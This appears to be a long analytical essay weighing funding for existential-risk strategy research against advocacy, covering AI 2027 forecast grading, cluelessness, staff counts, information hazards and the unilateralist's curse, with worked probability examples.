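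One critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called the scenario a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

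In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Some of them were:

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
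| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the team estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the takeoff to superintelligence began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. The team corrected these dates by dividing by 0.65, which gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

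The 65% is less reliable than it looks. The team averaged over categories of predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, partly because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can handle was at 104% of the pace in the team's central model, but at 66% of the pace in a graph the team had published with an error. The score for how much AI speeds up research was 17%. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

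The team was also assessing its own work. An outside account, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), did not recheck the numbers, though it also concluded that the scenario was right about AI agents, which did well at coding and research but disappointed as consumer products.

A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* raised a more serious problem. Unlike predictions about revenue and benchmarks, a claim that a model is aligned can't be graded until something goes badly wrong. Someone deciding whether to support drastic measures needs to know whether AI systems will turn against people, and good revenue forecasts provide very little evidence about that.

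Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast was careful and came close on spending and hardware costs, but it failed because it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%.

*AI 2027* passes the test in a limited way. The idea of self-improving AI was old, but the dates gave people with twenty-year plans a specific reason to prepare for a much shorter period, and a way to tell whether that reason was getting stronger. Most strategy research never gets feedback like the grading of *AI 2027*. After that grading, the team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in the model behind them.

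### Are the ideas running out?

In October 2025 the forum writer OscarD read the collection *Essays on Longtermism* as if he were a junior adviser looking for new insights that should change what a large organisation does. He reports in *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find* that he found surprisingly few such insights. Many essays restated known ideas, relied on assumptions he didn't share, or had little practical use.

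He thought such books mainly help to make a subject respectable in universities, and that new ideas appear earlier in forum posts and working papers, so he did not conclude that the ideas had run out. His list of ideas that would have passed includes the vulnerable world hypothesis and the work on better futures, both from after 2015. A commenter agreed that ideas had become harder to find since about 2017, and preferred work on the details of the present world to more abstract thinking.

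Yarrow Bouchard was harsher two months later. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* argues that every proposed intervention Bouchard could find failed at least one of four criteria, and that nobody should call an idea practically important until it has produced solid advice. By that standard, gradual disempowerment and better futures are both still unproven.

Daniel was probably too pessimistic in thinking that researchers had found nearly everything they could. But the best newer results are mostly about AI, where researchers have new facts to work with because so much has changed. That fits his suspicion that little was left to find by abstract reasoning alone.

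### Did policy have to wait?

In 2017, Carrick Flynn wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that many areas of concrete AI policy were "necessarily on hold" until strategy research advanced. He didn't know whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He had even heard minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might be harmful and that weaker cyber security might be good. Mistakes would be hard to reverse, because people who have just lobbied for a law can't easily get the opposite law passed.

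Flynn thought only three or four recommendations to governments were robust. These were to fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, fund joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who commented on the draft, had doubts about the joint projects because they might leak information or politicise the subject. He suggested that subsidies for developers who accept inspections might work instead.

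Some readers objected at once. One, who claimed an inside view of Washington, pointed out that China had just published a national AI strategy and American think tanks were hiring. He argued that if careful people held back, others would make policy with less thought and gain the influence. Another doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear and suggested starting with policies that people could correct as they learned.

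Governments have acted on AI even though there is still no agreement on strategy. The European Union, for example, adopted its AI Act in 2024. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, described the plan in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* as closer to three dozen objectives than to one cohesive strategy. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that advocates disagree about whether drawing public attention to AI makes the politics of AI dangerously volatile. In *AI #197*, thezvi complains that people who reject handing the future over to AI still haven't said what they would do instead.

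So Flynn was wrong if he meant that policy would have to wait. His notice withdrawing his endorsement of the post gives no reason, so it isn't clear which part he changed his mind about. His worry about bad policy is still unresolved, because a law's passage is not evidence that it helps.

Some laws also need less strategy than others. A duty to report serious accidents would probably be useful whether AI progress turned out fast or slow, and the experts in GovAI's survey largely agreed on safety practices despite their other differences. It is harder to decide whether to slow down domestic AI companies, because that depends on what other countries would do. Flynn's argument still applies to such decisions.

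### Whether anyone can know the long-run effects

Some philosophers argue that more good ideas wouldn't be enough, because nobody can tell whether any strategy makes the long-term future better or worse. Hilary Greaves gave the best-known account of this problem in a 2016 paper on *cluelessness*, and Anthony DiGiovanni extended it in 2025 with his work on *unawareness*.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note in *The case for strong longtermism* that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. If everyone counts equally no matter when they live, most of the effects that matter are probably in the distant future.

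Some of these effects can be ignored. If a member of the foundation's staff drives to work instead of cycling, the traffic changes slightly, some couples meet at different times, and different children are born. One of their descendants may become a tyrant. But cycling could just as easily have led to a tyrant, so the possibilities cancel out.

Greaves argues that other effects don't cancel. The foundation's campaign for tighter oversight of laboratories might prevent a terrible accident, but it might also delay vaccines. Or it might get governments used to controlling research, which could later help them to contain dangerous technology or to oppress people. There are reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and these reasons work in such different ways that the staff can't assume they balance.

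Suppose the evidence only allows the staff to say that the campaign's chance of success, *p*, is somewhere between 35% and 75%. As before, success cuts the risk by 10 units and failure adds 8, so the expected result is

$$10p-8(1-p)=18p-8$$

This ranges from −1.7 to 5.5, so the staff can't say whether the campaign is better than doing nothing. The two aren't equally good either. If they were, adding half a unit of guaranteed benefit to the campaign would make it the better option. But that would only move the range to between −1.2 and 6.0, and the staff still couldn't say which is better.

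Unawareness makes this worse. The staff have never thought of most of the campaign's possible effects, and have only a vague idea of many others. Even if they settled on a 60% chance of success, the total would be 2.8 + *u*, where *u* stands for everything they have missed. The campaign is worth doing only if *u* is above −2.8, and they have no evidence about *u*. They can't assume that it averages out at zero without a reason to think the unknown effects are balanced. More research would move a few effects from *u* into the known part, but what remained could still outweigh them. Doing the research would also have unknown effects.

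If this is right, it may be the most important result strategy research has produced, and it undermines most of the others. (It may not be entirely new either. When someone proposed Greaves's paper in answer to Daniel's question, Daniel replied that the basic problem was already present in discussions from 2013, including a piece by Brian Tomasik.)

Even if people have to act and use their best guess, their decisions can be more or less arbitrary. In this example, the campaign beats doing nothing only if *p* is above about 44%, and one person might guess 55% and another 40% without either being able to justify the figure.

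A more promising reply appeals to experience. Let *v* be the value an action seems to have, and *q* the chance that overlooked considerations turn it into an equally large harm. The expected value is then

$$(1-q)v-qv=(1-2q)v$$

which is positive as long as *q* is below one half. Researchers could look at how often later arguments have reversed old recommendations. The advice to worry more about human-made risks than natural ones has held up well, while Bostrom's advice on nanotechnology changed six times in one talk, though he chose that example to show how such reversals happen. The trouble is that a recommendation can survive decades of argument and still have bad effects over a million years. Someone who takes unawareness seriously will deny that the historical record shows *q* to be below one half.

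The best reply is that strategists often need only to compare options. Suppose a vaccine platform would cut the chance of a pandemic that kills billions by three percentage points, and a stockpile would cut it by two. Let *W* be the value of preventing such a pandemic, including all the effects that nobody has thought of. The platform is then better by 0.01*W*. Strategists don't have to know how large *W* is, only that it is positive. Each option will also have some unknown side effects of its own, but the largest unknowns, the long-run effects of preventing the pandemic, are the same for both.

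The remaining question is whether *W* is positive. Saving the billions of people who would otherwise die is an excellent reason to treat it as positive. Someone who is clueless about effects on the distant future could set them aside and decide based on the effects they do understand, an approach known as *bracketing*. They could then no longer claim to know what is best for the whole of history, but most people's opposition to pandemics never depended on that claim.

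The reply is much less useful for choosing between work on pandemics and work on AI, or between helping humanity survive and making its future better. These options have different goals and different unknown effects, so the unknowns don't cancel out. If the foundation chose based on the effects it understands, it would mostly be choosing on behalf of people alive today and their children.

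## How much is done, who uses it, and the case for funding action instead

Very few people do strategy research as their main job. 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. It doesn't explain how it reached that figure, but its list of possible employers makes the estimate believable. It lists eleven organisations, not including Convergence Analysis, and calls Forethought the clearest example of one focused on AI macrostrategy. Several of the others do the work as a sideline. Redwood Research mostly works on controlling and aligning AI systems, while Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) are grantmakers. Rethink Priorities had a new AI strategy team that hadn't yet published anything.

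Other parts of AI safety are much larger. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese of about 500 people in non-technical AI safety work, such as governance and advocacy. McAleese counted about 600 people in technical safety research, and only 400 in the two fields together in 2022. If "dozens" means 24 to 96, strategists make up 2% to 9% of the 2025 total.

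| Who is counted | Estimate | How |
|---|---|---|
| People doing dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI (2026) | Probably dozens | 80,000 Hours gives no method |
| Technical AI safety staff (2025) | About 600 | McAleese estimated the staff of 70 organisations |
| Non-technical AI safety staff (2025) | About 500 | McAleese estimated the staff of 45 organisations |
| Researchers in US AI governance (2025) | 202.5 | Jason Green-Lowe sorted people by job title |
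| Advocates in US AI governance (2025) | 55.75 | Same method |

These figures are rough. McAleese put the Center on Long-Term Risk's staff at five, while Green-Lowe counted 12 research positions there. McAleese put the staff of a Berkeley centre at ten, but a researcher there thought the true number was about 18. He put a Cambridge centre at 25, but someone there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He also left out people who study AI safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations.

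The definitions matter even more. McAleese classed the AI Futures Project as an advocacy organisation, whereas 80,000 Hours lists it under macrostrategy. Epoch AI has about 20 staff. Many of them would count under the broad definition of strategy research, which includes fact-finding, but almost none under the narrow one. Adding one organisation of that size could nearly double the low estimate of 24.

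The counts in the table cover only AI work. They would leave out someone who compares nuclear war with engineered pandemics unless the work also concerned AI, so the foundation can't use them to judge whether its own field is short of strategists. The counts are of people rather than spending, but at an assumed $200,000 per person per year, 24 to 96 strategists would cost roughly $5 million to $19 million a year, which a single large funder could afford.

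Two of the best-known places for this work have closed. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024. Sandberg's final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, describes a "gradual suffocation" and, according to The Decoder, suggests that the institute might have survived if it had put more effort into university politics. This is mostly the institute's side of the story, but it doesn't suggest that funders or readers had lost interest, since the fundraising ban would have been unnecessary if nobody had wanted to fund the institute. Some of the work continued elsewhere, for example at GovAI, which had become independent.

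The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre, published a research agenda in 2024 and has since shut down. 80,000 Hours reports the closure without giving a reason, so the two closures are not enough to show a trend with one cause.

They do leave newcomers with fewer places to work. 80,000 Hours says there are few jobs in macrostrategy and that employers are very selective. People can work independently or within a university department, but 80,000 Hours thinks they usually achieve less that way because they get less feedback and have fewer ways to reach decision makers.

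### From findings to funders and governments

It is hard to show that strategy research has influenced anyone, because a decision maker may read a report and then do what they would have done anyway.

The clearest customer for strategy research has been a funder, Open Philanthropy. By late 2020, it had made 37 grants motivated at least partly by AI governance. Some of them, including its support for GovAI, were meant to help it learn which intermediate goals would improve the outcome. It also commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey of such goals.

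It is less clear whether the answers changed its grants. In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals, because its expectations were still changing as it learned more. The next year he named some research he found especially informative, including forecasts of AI progress and studies of the semiconductor supply chain. But he thought this research had added only a little clarity, not enough to show which goals were robustly good. One can infer that it affected how he thought about grants, but he did not name a grant that he made or refused because of it.

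He also said, in reply to a reader, that people had done a fair amount of unpublished work on intermediate goals over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. That is a bad sign for the usefulness of such research, although the people it failed to convince may sometimes have been right.

The best-known government example is Toby Ord's advice to the United Nations. 80,000 Hours reports that after Ord wrote *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he was invited to advise the Secretary-General's office and then contributed to a major UN report. The report called for AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks, and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. Ord's access and contribution are documented, but 80,000 Hours says only that the proposals were "in keeping with" many of his ideas,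 which would also be true if other contributors had suggested them first. Governments also may never set up the institutions the report recommended.

80,000 Hours gives three further examples of influence: concern for the welfare of AI systems, for future generations and for wild animals. These are largely about whose interests count, which is values research in the 2019 classification, so they are poor evidence that funding more strategy research would be useful. A more relevant example is 80,000 Hours' claim that macrostrategy helped to widen work on AI beyond misalignment, for instance to AI-assisted pandemics. However, it says that macrostrategy "partly" motivated the change, and doesn't estimate how much.

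A much better documented case concerns nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and over a million people worked at its nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others on how to keep the arsenal under control. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar built a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks. The resulting programme had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

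This case has a named report, a meeting, a senator who said it affected him, and a law, but it's still uncertain how much difference the report made. Carter himself recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so the report may mainly have helped the law pass sooner or with more votes. The research was also fairly close to action, since it started from the assumption that loose nuclear weapons were a serious danger and focused on what to do about them. In the terms of 2019, much of it was tactics research.

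The meeting mattered as much as the report. A foundation president had got Carter into it, and Carter stayed afterwards to draft the bill with three of the senators' aides. He worked as a researcher, an advocate and a drafter within the same few weeks.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington. In 2025 he argued that the AI safety community was funding far too much research and far too little of the work Carter did after finishing his report. He said plenty of good proposals already existed, but many were "orphans", with nobody to turn them into legal text or promote them in Congress.

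He ranked work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators can change those incentives directly. Advocates are one step away because they persuade legislators, and people who draft laws for advocates to promote are two steps away. Comments on somebody else's proposal, or suggestions for a new one, are three steps away. General predictions and lists of considerations are at least four steps away, and he thought most AI governance research belonged there. If any step between the research and the incentives is missing, the research has no effect.

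His arithmetic starts from an analogy with building houses. If a thousand people are building, it makes sense to employ a full-time surveyor, because a better layout helps all of them, but if there are only two people, both should build. Similarly, research that makes advocates more effective is worth little if there are hardly any advocates.

A simple formula shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that progress on policy depends on the number of advocates *A* and researchers *R* as

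$$P=A^{\alpha}R^{\beta}$$

where α and β measure how much progress responds to a given percentage increase in each. One more advocate is then worth

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\times\frac{R}{A}$$

times as much as one more researcher. On Green-Lowe's count, *R*/*A* is 202.5/55.75, or about 3.6. If 1% more advocacy does as much good as 1% more research, an extra advocate is worth 3.6 extra researchers. The existing balance would be right only if 1% more research did 3.6 times as much good as 1% more advocacy.

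He made the count from public websites and LinkedIn profiles, sorting people by job title and dividing managers according to what their staff did. He kept the list private but offered to show it to people he trusted. He left out government employees, professors with no link to a policy institute, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI. He also left out the ten people at his own group, because most major AI safety funders had turned the group down and he expected its staff to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, and counting Epoch's staff as researchers instead would raise it to 4.0. Some researchers also talk to officials. He estimated that if every researcher spent a tenth of their time doing so, half as effectively as professional advocates, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

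So his choices probably don't explain the imbalance, at least among people who favour some kind of AI regulation. But his researchers are mostly policy researchers, so the community could have too many policy papers and still have too few strategists. The papers he criticised include an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a discussion of who should develop tests for AI systems, and an economist's forecast of productivity growth. Few of them compare whole strategies for reducing existential risk. If there are only 24 to 96 strategists worldwide, there are 0.4 to 1.7 for each of his 56 American advocates, and fewer per advocate if advocates in other countries are included.

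Green-Lowe also accepted that abstract research was the right priority a decade earlier, when the field was new. That is close to the 2019 model, in which effort moves from strategy towards action as a field matures. His disagreement with Rozendal and colleagues is largely about how mature the field is. They allowed that enough usable knowledge might already exist. The Convergence Analysis article counts working out whether to continue strategy research as part of that research.

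Green-Lowe also complained that funders can't see whether a paper on AI governance helped, only whether other researchers cited it, so they can't improve much with practice. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for, say, providing the number of flats they had promised. He found no comparable scoring system at the major AI safety funders. He estimated that their grantmaking teams had four academic thinkers for every political advocate, which he thought biased them towards research.

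Written criteria seem like a good idea, but the lack of feedback is not a reason to favor advocacy. A funder can count an advocate's meetings with members of Congress, but would learn as little about the risk of extinction from that count as from a count of citations. The CeSIA essay, which supports Green-Lowe's position, concedes that the effects of advocacy are mostly hard to see.

### Whether people know what to ask for

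The CeSIA essay takes its ratio from Green-Lowe, so it is not independent evidence for that ratio. It argues that there should be one advocate for every researcher, or even three, because companies and governments are ignoring measures that researchers already recommend. One of its examples, screening orders for synthetic DNA, is also on the foundation's list of options. The American AI Action Plan mentions this screening, but it is still not mandatory.

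The essay also cites ratings of AI companies' risk management by SaferAI, a research organisation. The best company scored 35%, and one that combined the best practices of all of them would score 59%. This supports the essay's argument, since even the best company could gain 24 points by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. The other 41 points would require measures that no company has yet put into practice, and some of those may need research.

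Advocates face stronger opposition than researchers. In 2023, senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings about AI, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. But the field is small enough that one person can get lawmakers' attention. The essay reports that one employee of the advocacy group ControlAI persuaded Canadian members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement, which led to hearings on the risks of superintelligence. The hearings are a documented result, but whether they will lead to a good law is as uncertain as the effect of Ord's advice.

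Muehlhauser gave a different explanation of why money was hard to spend well. His three bottlenecks included a lack of strategic clarity but not a shortage of advocates. Timing explains part of the difference, because he was writing in 2021, before most politicians had heard of the problem, and advocates now have specific laws to defend. The two also differed on how much regulation would help. Green-Lowe believed that almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on doing nothing, because he expected unregulated companies to build something that kills people on a vast scale. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that tighter regulation would help at all.

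The CeSIA essay answers such doubts by arguing that if the risk of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than locking in bad rules. But while a high risk makes it more important to act well, it doesn't show that a particular law would lower the risk. A law that gives more reckless developers the lead does more damage when the risk is already high. The argument works better for measures that are unlikely to backfire, like DNA screening or a duty to report accidents.

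The essay also relies on strategy research to estimate what political will could achieve. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, who first estimated that moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. He later raised the second figure to about 19%, which reduced the estimated benefit of a successful campaign for Plan A by almost a third, from 38 percentage points to 26. The essay's list of research worth funding includes studies of this kind, some of which could show its own strategy to be harmful.

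Funders have reason to do their own calculations, because almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Green-Lowe's group was short of money, the CeSIA essay declares a conflict of interest, and the 2019 article came from an organisation that does strategy research.

### One more strategist or one more advocate

Suppose a funder can pay one more salary. A group of *N* advocates is campaigning for a goal, and achieving it has probability *q* of being good. Each advocate does one unit of good if it is good and one unit of harm if it is bad. The expected value of an additional advocate is then 2*q* − 1.

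A strategist might instead find a better goal, with a probability of *q* + Δ of being good. If a share *a* of the advocates switch to it, the strategist adds 2*aN*Δ. The strategist is the better choice when

$$\Delta>\frac{2q-1}{2aN}$$

The units cancel, so the funder doesn't need to know how persuasive the advocates are, as long as they would be equally persuasive about either goal. The table shows how much the strategist would have to raise the probability that the goal is good.

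| Advocates | Chance that the present goal is good | Needed if all of them follow the strategist | Needed if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 70% | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 56 | 95% | 0.8 points | 8.0 points (impossible) |
| 5 | 70% | 4.0 points | 40 points (impossible) |
| 5 | 95% | 9.0 points (impossible) | 90 points (impossible) |

Some of these are impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. Even a mediocre strategist is worth hiring when 56 advocates will listen and their goal is doubtful. But if there are five advocates and their goal is almost certainly good, a sixth advocate would do more than any strategist could.

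*N* is often smaller than it looks. The CeSIA essay complains that AI safety advocates each push their own proposal, while industry lobbyists agree that they want less regulation. A strategist can't redirect fifty-six people as one group if they are working on twenty different proposals. Muehlhauser's experience suggests that *a* may be low too, and in the earlier foundation example, a study is worth buying only if the trustees have more than about a 13% chance of acting on it. However, a good finding may guide people for years after the strategist has left, and the formula doesn't include that benefit.

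A funder can find out some of this with fairly little effort. It can ask advocates how they chose their goal and what evidence would make them drop it. If they say nothing would, *a* is close to zero and a strategist's work would be wasted on them. It can ask opponents of the goal for their best argument that it would do harm, and see whether the advocates have an answer. It can also check whether anyone acted on a candidate's earlier work, and how.

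There may be no need to choose entirely between research and action. Green-Lowe suggested that someone who has spent four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours getting it to a person with the power to act on it. That is about 5% more work, and it would be worth the time even if it only raised the share of advocates or officials who use the result from 10% to 11%.

The foundation would probably reach different answers for different parts of its programme. Mandatory DNA screening has a clear purpose and little obvious potential to backfire, so another advocate looks like the better hire. But the staff still don't know whether the public campaign for tighter oversight of laboratories would make scientists more careful or more hostile. Hiring more people to run it before anyone has studied that would mostly increase its effect, whether good or bad.

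## How strategy research can do harm

A study of an oversight campaign could do harm even if nobody ever ran the campaign. Rozendal and colleagues accept that strategy research can waste money and talent, release dangerous information, or leave important people more confused, but they still consider it safer than direct action.

### Dangerous information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his scheme, distinguishes several kinds. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known.

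Strategists rarely produce dangerous data, but a survey of risks can easily draw attention to dangerous ideas. Suppose the foundation's staff rank the ways a group might cause a pandemic, by likely damage and by how poorly the world is defended against each. The ranking would help a funder because it separates a few serious dangers from many unlikely ones, and it would help an attacker for the same reason. It could do so even if every fact in it came from published papers. The staff can avoid part of the problem by writing about defences, for example by arguing for cleaner air in buildings without describing any attack.

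A published plan can also help people who want to stop it. The foundation meant to negotiate safety rules with scientists first and to start a public campaign if the talks failed. If the scientists read the plan, some might negotiate more seriously, but others might refuse to talk to an organisation that was preparing to attack them in the newspapers. Rozendal and colleagues generally advise against publicly identifying such conflicts unless the other side already knows about the planners and their plans. Secrecy is also risky, since scientists who discovered a hidden plan would have good reason not to trust the foundation again.

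### Confusion

According to Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards*, information hazards arise only from true information. False or badly explained claims do harm in another way, which Rozendal and colleagues call strategic confusion. Poor research can mislead its readers, and it makes good research harder to find. If a field has 20 good papers and nobody can tell them from 80 bad ones, a trustee with time to read ten will read about two good ones.

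Research can also do harm by overstating uncertainty, because careful people may then hold back while careless people carry on. Suppose five careful laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and five careless ones each have a 5% chance. The expected number of accidents is 0.30 a year. If a report persuades the careful laboratories to stop, the number falls to 0.25 if nobody takes over their work, but rises to 0.50 if careless laboratories take over all of it. The report increases the expected number of accidents if careless laboratories take over more than a fifth of the work.

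Some of Flynn's readers made the same point about AI policy in 2017, when he advised people to wait. The remedy can't be to hide uncertainty, but a strategist who doesn't know whether a campaign would help can still say which precautions make sense either way.

### Ten researchers and one harmful paper

Suppose that ten researchers have each discovered the same dangerous fact, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

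$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that harmful research can be published even if nobody is selfish or generally biased towards publishing. When several people could each publish the same finding, the most optimistic of them may do so even if the others decide against it. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the number of people grows, because the most optimistic person is then likely to be further from the truth. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

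The problem also works in reverse if any one of the ten can block a paper. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a useful paper to be dangerous, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. So a funder that lets every adviser veto publication reduces the risk of publishing a dangerous paper but increases the risk of blocking a useful one.

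The table compares four ways of deciding. The last column assumes that all ten researchers rely on the same expert, who has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| Who decides | Harmful paper appears | Useful paper is held back | Harmful paper appears if all ten share one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each researcher alone | 40% | Almost never | 5% |
| One researcher, picked in advance | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| At least six must agree to publish | 0.0003% | 0.006% | 5% |
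| All ten must agree to publish | Almost never | 40% | 5% |

Voting looks almost perfect if people's errors are independent, but it achieves nothing if they all make the same errors. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gave the similar example of a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru. Their agreement is little better evidence than the guru's opinion alone. Researchers on existential risk often read the same few writers, so the real figures probably lie between those for independent errors and those for shared errors.

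### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should first share their evidence and reasoning. This may settle their disagreement, but they may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments. If a dangerous fact is involved, they may also disagree about whether to tell the others that fact.

Another remedy is to be more cautious than one's own judgement suggests, as sensible bidders are at an auction. A person considering an initiative can ask what it is probably worth if everybody else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best rule for a simple case, in which the initiative's true value and each person's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If four people can each act alone, each should act only when their own estimate is above 1, rather than above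 zero.

This rule cuts the chance that at least one of them acts from about 50% to 9% if the true value is −1, but it also cuts that chance from 99% to 77% if the true value is +0.5. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, and anyone who tried would have to guess how many others were in the same position.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explores the possibility that a person may also learn from what the others have done. If several capable people could have published a finding years ago and didn't, they may have seen a danger, or they may have been busy or thought the finding too obvious to write up.

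The remaining remedy is to defer to the group about what to do while keeping one's own opinion, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could hold a vote, follow an existing institution or let one arbitrarily chosen member decide. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when many agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the safety problems together. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help develop bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse.

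Deferring has its own problems. An institution may be biased, and if each country follows its own laws, the most permissive country decides for the world. A vote among people who are able to act leaves out those who never acquired the ability because they thought the idea was bad, as well as everyone else the decision affects. In *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message, Sandberg admitted that he intuitively disliked his own paper's advice to defer to consensus.

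That dislike has some basis in history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They also concede that their principle seems to imply Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

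*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that a general rule of conformity would slow progress in most fields. It says that people who want to stop an action should point to a specific harm, and that the dangers in areas such as weapons technology are already well understood. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the curse to shut down an argument, but it is less convincing for a danger that strategists have only just noticed, because nobody else has had a chance to understand it.

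Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a better way to decide when the curse matters, which is to ask whether society has later safeguards against mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch such problems. The curse is serious where society has no such protection. Armstrong's examples are rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and existential risk often involves all three.

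### Whether to do the work in public

The 2019 article also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, where readers argued about whether strategy research should be public. One reader had heard that a fair amount of AI strategy work was happening in private documents at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. The reader wanted a separate public discussion, partly because groups that work differently are likely to have different blind spots.

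Another reader thought public strategy research probably did more harm than good, since good work would run into information hazards and bad work would create confusion. Someone replied that this was far too strong, because strategy research covers much more than how to deal with rivals, and cited the paper on the unilateralist's curse as public work that had been worth doing. The critic answered that such papers came out of private discussions, and that a private process could still produce public results.

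Readers also disagreed about whether the average project does any good. One urged rich funders to back many strange ideas, as investors do with start-ups. Another replied that this works only if the average result is positive, and that large changes to a complex system are more likely to do harm unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Muehlhauser's example of a grant that might do harm supports this warning, because that possibility halved the grant's expected value. But someone pointed out that such general doubts also apply to doing nothing. The second reader then said that funders need a model of the system that predicts at least somewhat better than chance, and building one is a kind of strategy research.

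Supporters of public work argued that wider criticism improves ideas and that newcomers can't learn from documents they never see. In one small example, a population biologist was able to correct Aird's map of questions only because it was public. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the case for secrecy. One critic declined to discuss specific dangers in public, which was consistent with the critic's position, but meant other readers couldn't check whether the dangers were serious.

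Some private work isn't dangerous. In another LessWrong discussion, someone who had run a research organisation said they had tried many times to get unpublished strategic ideas written up, and that paying people to do it mostly failed. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* notes that visible attempts to suppress information can also backfire, because they suggest the information is worth having.

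Private review followed by publication seems the best default, with a few findings held back. The foundation could ask several people who don't share its assumptions whether any passage in a draft would help an attacker more than a defender. At least one reviewer should come from outside its usual circle, or the foundation will have the problem in the last column of the table.

### Whether it is safer than acting

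Rozendal and colleagues give three reasons why strategy research is less likely to do harm directly. Its recommendations are general, so they are less likely to be wrong. They are also further from implementation, which leaves more time to correct them. And strategists can change their methods, or stop, in response to what they learn. Rozendal and colleagues admit they examined the risks only briefly and ask for more work on the claim.

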